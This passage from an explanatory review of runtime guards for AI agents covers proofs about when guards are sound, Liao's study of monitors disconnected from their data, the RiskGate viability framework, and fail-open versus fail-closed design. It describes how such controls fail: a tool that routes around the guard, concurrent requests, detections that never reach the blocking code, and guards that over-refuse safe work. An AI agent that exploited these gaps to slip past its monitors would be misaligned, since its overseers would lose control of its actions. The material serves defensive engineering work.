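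Ferrando also proves that the agent's completed actions will never break the rules if four conditions hold:

1. Every action with an effect passes through a point where the guard can hold it.
2. The guard checks one request at a time, against the actions that have actually been completed.
3. A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe request.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the guard, really does stop the request.

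The first condition fails if the guard covers the email tool but the agent can also send email through a general tool for running commands. The second can fail when an agent works on several things at once. Suppose one approval covers one payment and two payment requests arrive together. If the guard checks both before it releases either, the approval is still unused at both checks, so both payments go through. The guard has to check and release each request as a single step.

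### When one refusal blocks everything afterwards

A monitor may record a violation even when the guard blocks the unsafe request. Suppose the monitor's rule is "the agent never requests a repair without approval". If the agent requests a repair without approval and the guard blocks it, the agent has still made the request, so the monitor correctly reports a violation from then on. A guard that blocks whenever its monitor reports a violation will then refuse every later request, including safe ones.

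Ferrando warns that resetting the monitor after each refusal can erase approvals, cancellations and other history that the monitor still needs. In a made-up example, server A may restart only with an operator's approval, while server B may restart unless an operator has forbidden it. An operator approves A's restart and forbids B's. The agent then asks to delete a database, and the guard refuses. If the monitor resets at that point, it loses both instructions and will wrongly block A's restart and allow B's.

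| Operator's instruction | Next request | Permanent violation | Reset after refusal | Check of current request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a restart of A | Restart A | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Permitted |
| Forbid a restart of B | Restart B | Blocked | Wrongly permitted | Blocked |

The last column shows the solution Ferrando recommends. The monitor checks whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened, and treats the refused deletion as an attempt that had no effect. A separate audit monitor can keep the permanent record of violations. In Ferrando's tests, the guard blocked a secret report and then correctly permitted a public one.

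Blocked attempts can still affect such a monitor by advancing its step count. In the incident-response test, each attempt counted as a step, whether or not the guard allowed it, so six blocked requests in a row would make a new approval too old to use. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden action could lose permission for an allowed one, which is safe but could puzzle its operator. If the limit is meant to keep approvals recent, measuring their age in minutes instead of steps avoids this problem.

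### A guard that runs but receives nothing

Agent frameworks change often. An update might move a tool's arguments to a new field while the monitor keeps reading the old one. The monitor would run on time, find nothing wrong and permit everything. A watchdog would not detect the problem because the monitor's heartbeat would be normal.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) searched public records of software repairs for faults of this kind. In one case, a detector found a forbidden pattern in a model's output and reported it correctly, but the framework never passed the result to the code that blocks output, so the text went through. The Airbus A340's fuel warning failed in a similar way when one device detected the low fuel level and another ignored its signal.

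To confirm a case, Liao ran the software from just before the repair and from just after it. Both versions received the same "canary", a harmless marker that the guard ought to catch. A case counted only if it met six conditions:

1. Liao could identify the faulty version and the repaired one.
2. Tests, documentation or developers' discussions showed that the guard was meant to cover this kind of data.
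3. The canary appeared only in the part of the data that the repair affected.
4. The monitor's code ran in the faulty version.
5. The canary either didn't reach the monitor or didn't lead to the right decision.
6. The repaired version corrected that same failure.

The third condition matters because a marker copied into every field would also appear in a field the faulty monitor could read, so the test would pass despite the fault. The study excluded both crashes and faults that made the guard block too much.

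Eighteen cases from 11 groups of projects met all six conditions. In 14 of them, the fault affected an action such as blocking text or interrupting a tool. In the other four, it affected logs or the information given to a later safety check.

| Broken link | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data in an unexpected place | 5 | A monitor recognised a forbidden tool call inside a message, but the label it needed was only on the outer message, so the framework discarded the match |
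| Detection not connected to action | 5 | The pattern detector's result never reached the blocking code |
| Wrong source | 4 | A monitor read harmless text while separate data specified the actual tool call |
| Unchecked kind of input | 4 | A monitor checked text but not images |

In nine cases, the guard was already supposed to cover the affected data. In another eight, developers had added a new kind of input without extending the guard to it. Liao put the remaining case in neither group.

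Each of the 18 cases documents a guard's failure and repair, but none documents the guard working beforehand. The cases prove that a guard can run normally while cut off from its evidence, but not that an update broke a guard that used to work. They also don't record when each fault began, so nobody can calculate how long the guard was failing.

The number of cases also doesn't show how common such faults are. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, and searching for repairs misses faults that nobody has noticed. A later search of 300 recently closed code changes confirmed one more case and left three unresolved, while a random batch of 55 accepted changes contained none. These figures count repairs among code changes, so they can't show what share of guards are broken.

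Canaries can still help prevent such faults. Liao compared several kinds of test on five of the cases, and ordinary functional tests passed in all five. In two, a test of whether the monitor had detected the canary also missed the fault, which was between the detection and the action. Developers could run a complete canary test after every update, and operators could run one daily on the live guard to reveal latent faults.

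### The Agent Viability Framework

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies viability theory directly to agents. It covers agents that have permission for every action they take but still become unsafe over time. Its example is five bank transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a second person's approval.

Their Agent Viability Framework sets three conditions for a guard:

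1. Monitoring: it continuously estimates the agent's condition from its accumulated behaviour, not just from the latest request.
2. Anticipation: it detects that the agent is approaching a limit before the agent crosses it.
3. Monotonic restriction: its automatic interventions can tighten the agent's limits but never loosen them.

The guard allows an action only if the evidence that the agent is behaving normally outweighs an estimate of hidden risk by a set margin. The hidden risk has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. Marín and Chaudhary argue that all three are necessary, but only for guards that separate observed evidence from hidden risk in this way.

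The framework's central theorem is that the guard always has some way to keep the agent viable. This guarantee is limited, because the guard may stop the agent at any time and a stopped agent counts as viable. The car's latching brake gave a similar guarantee. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak" and leave open whether an agent could keep working within its limits without being stopped.

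The evidence for the RiskGate system consists of calculations and comparisons, with no measured detection rates. The RiskGate paper takes 11 failures of real agents from an earlier study and judges how well the system would cover each one, rating coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. In the paper's bank example, RiskGate's overall health score hardly changes. A separate rule about sequences blocks the fifth transfer, but $19,200 has already gone by then.

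A second calculation shows that anticipation can overestimate the time left before a limit is crossed. An agent screens 500 loan applications, and the gap between its refusal rates for a minority group and for everyone else grows steadily. The limit is 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the gap is 15.6 points, and the health score is 0.76 and falling by about 0.0006 per application. The system estimates the time left by dividing the score by its rate of fall, which gives about 1,219 more applications. The gap would cross its limit after about 181 more.

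The estimate is wrong because the health score is a weighted average of three measures, and the two healthy ones offset the decline of the third. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative because the true time can only be shorter, but overestimating the time is the dangerous error for a safety warning. In their example, a separate limit on the gap triggers an intervention at application 300, so the system doesn't depend on the estimate. They suggest predicting each measure separately, which would give the right answer here.

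The framework only partly covers the guard's own survival. Its description of the system's condition includes the guard's thresholds and the stability of the algorithm that adjusts them. If that algorithm becomes erratic, RiskGate returns to fixed, cautious thresholds. But no variable records whether the guard is running or still receiving data. If a fault of the kind Liao found cut off the records of tool calls, RiskGate's recent history would still contain only normal behaviour, and its health score could stay high.

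The theorem also assumes that the guard can issue the command to stop, which a crashed guard can't do. Marín and Chaudhary don't prove what happens if one stage of the guard fails or hangs, for example while waiting for a file. In terms of the composite model, their theorem covers the agent's condition while the shield is in the "working" state. An engineer could add a variable to their system, such as the time since a canary last reached the blocking code, and stop the agent when that time grew too long. A device outside the guard would have to stop the agent.

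Under monotonic restriction, automatic interventions can't loosen the guard's limits, even if a faulty reading made it tighten them too far. The agent may then refuse useful work until a person intervenes, as with the monitor that stayed in violation. Marín and Chaudhary accept this drawback because a person can reverse a wrongly blocked payment request but often can't recover money that has already gone.

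### What to do when the guard is unavailable

A guard for a software agent may be a service on another computer, which can crash or lose its connection. If the guard is down 0.1% of the time and an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, an average of one call a day will arrive during an outage. A fail-closed design refuses that call, which the agent can usually try again later, while a fail-open design carries it out unchecked.

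If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a single fail-open agent carries out an unchecked dangerous call about once every 1,000 days. A company with 1,000 such agents can expect one a day. As with the driverless car that failed open, the true risk may be higher, for example if a malformed request can crash the guard.

AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, the gate rejects an action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, its information about the robot is out of date, or its own program reports an error. They also rule out letting the robot carry out the model's raw command when the gate has crashed. Every command must therefore pass through the gate to reach the motors, so that none arrives if the gate is down.

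AgenticRV lets the designer choose between failing open and failing closed, but it can fail closed only where it can hold a request. If it only receives a notice that a tool has run, its failure policy can't prevent the tool's effect. AgenticRV also marks a monitor as out of sync if the monitor has missed an event, so the guard doesn't rely on an outdated history without warning.

Refusing every action is not always safe, so Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small set of emergency actions that people authorise in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. These actions have their own policy with narrow conditions. The proposal is a design. The reported experiments test how the gate handles unauthorised actions, but not what happens when the gate stops working.

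A software agent could have a similar set of emergency actions. Suppose the guard fails while an agent is moving a customer database that it has locked against changes. Refusing every call after that would leave customers unable to write to it. The emergency set might instead restore the last checkpoint, release the lock and alert an operator. Engineers should decide the order and details in advance, because releasing the lock before restoring the checkpoint could let customers write to a half-moved database.

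The emergency actions also have to work without the failed guard. For the database, a small separate program would need its own access to the checkpoint and the lock, and somebody would have to test it regularly. The program would also need to detect when the guard had failed. A crash would trigger the program, but a guard that kept running while receiving nothing would not.
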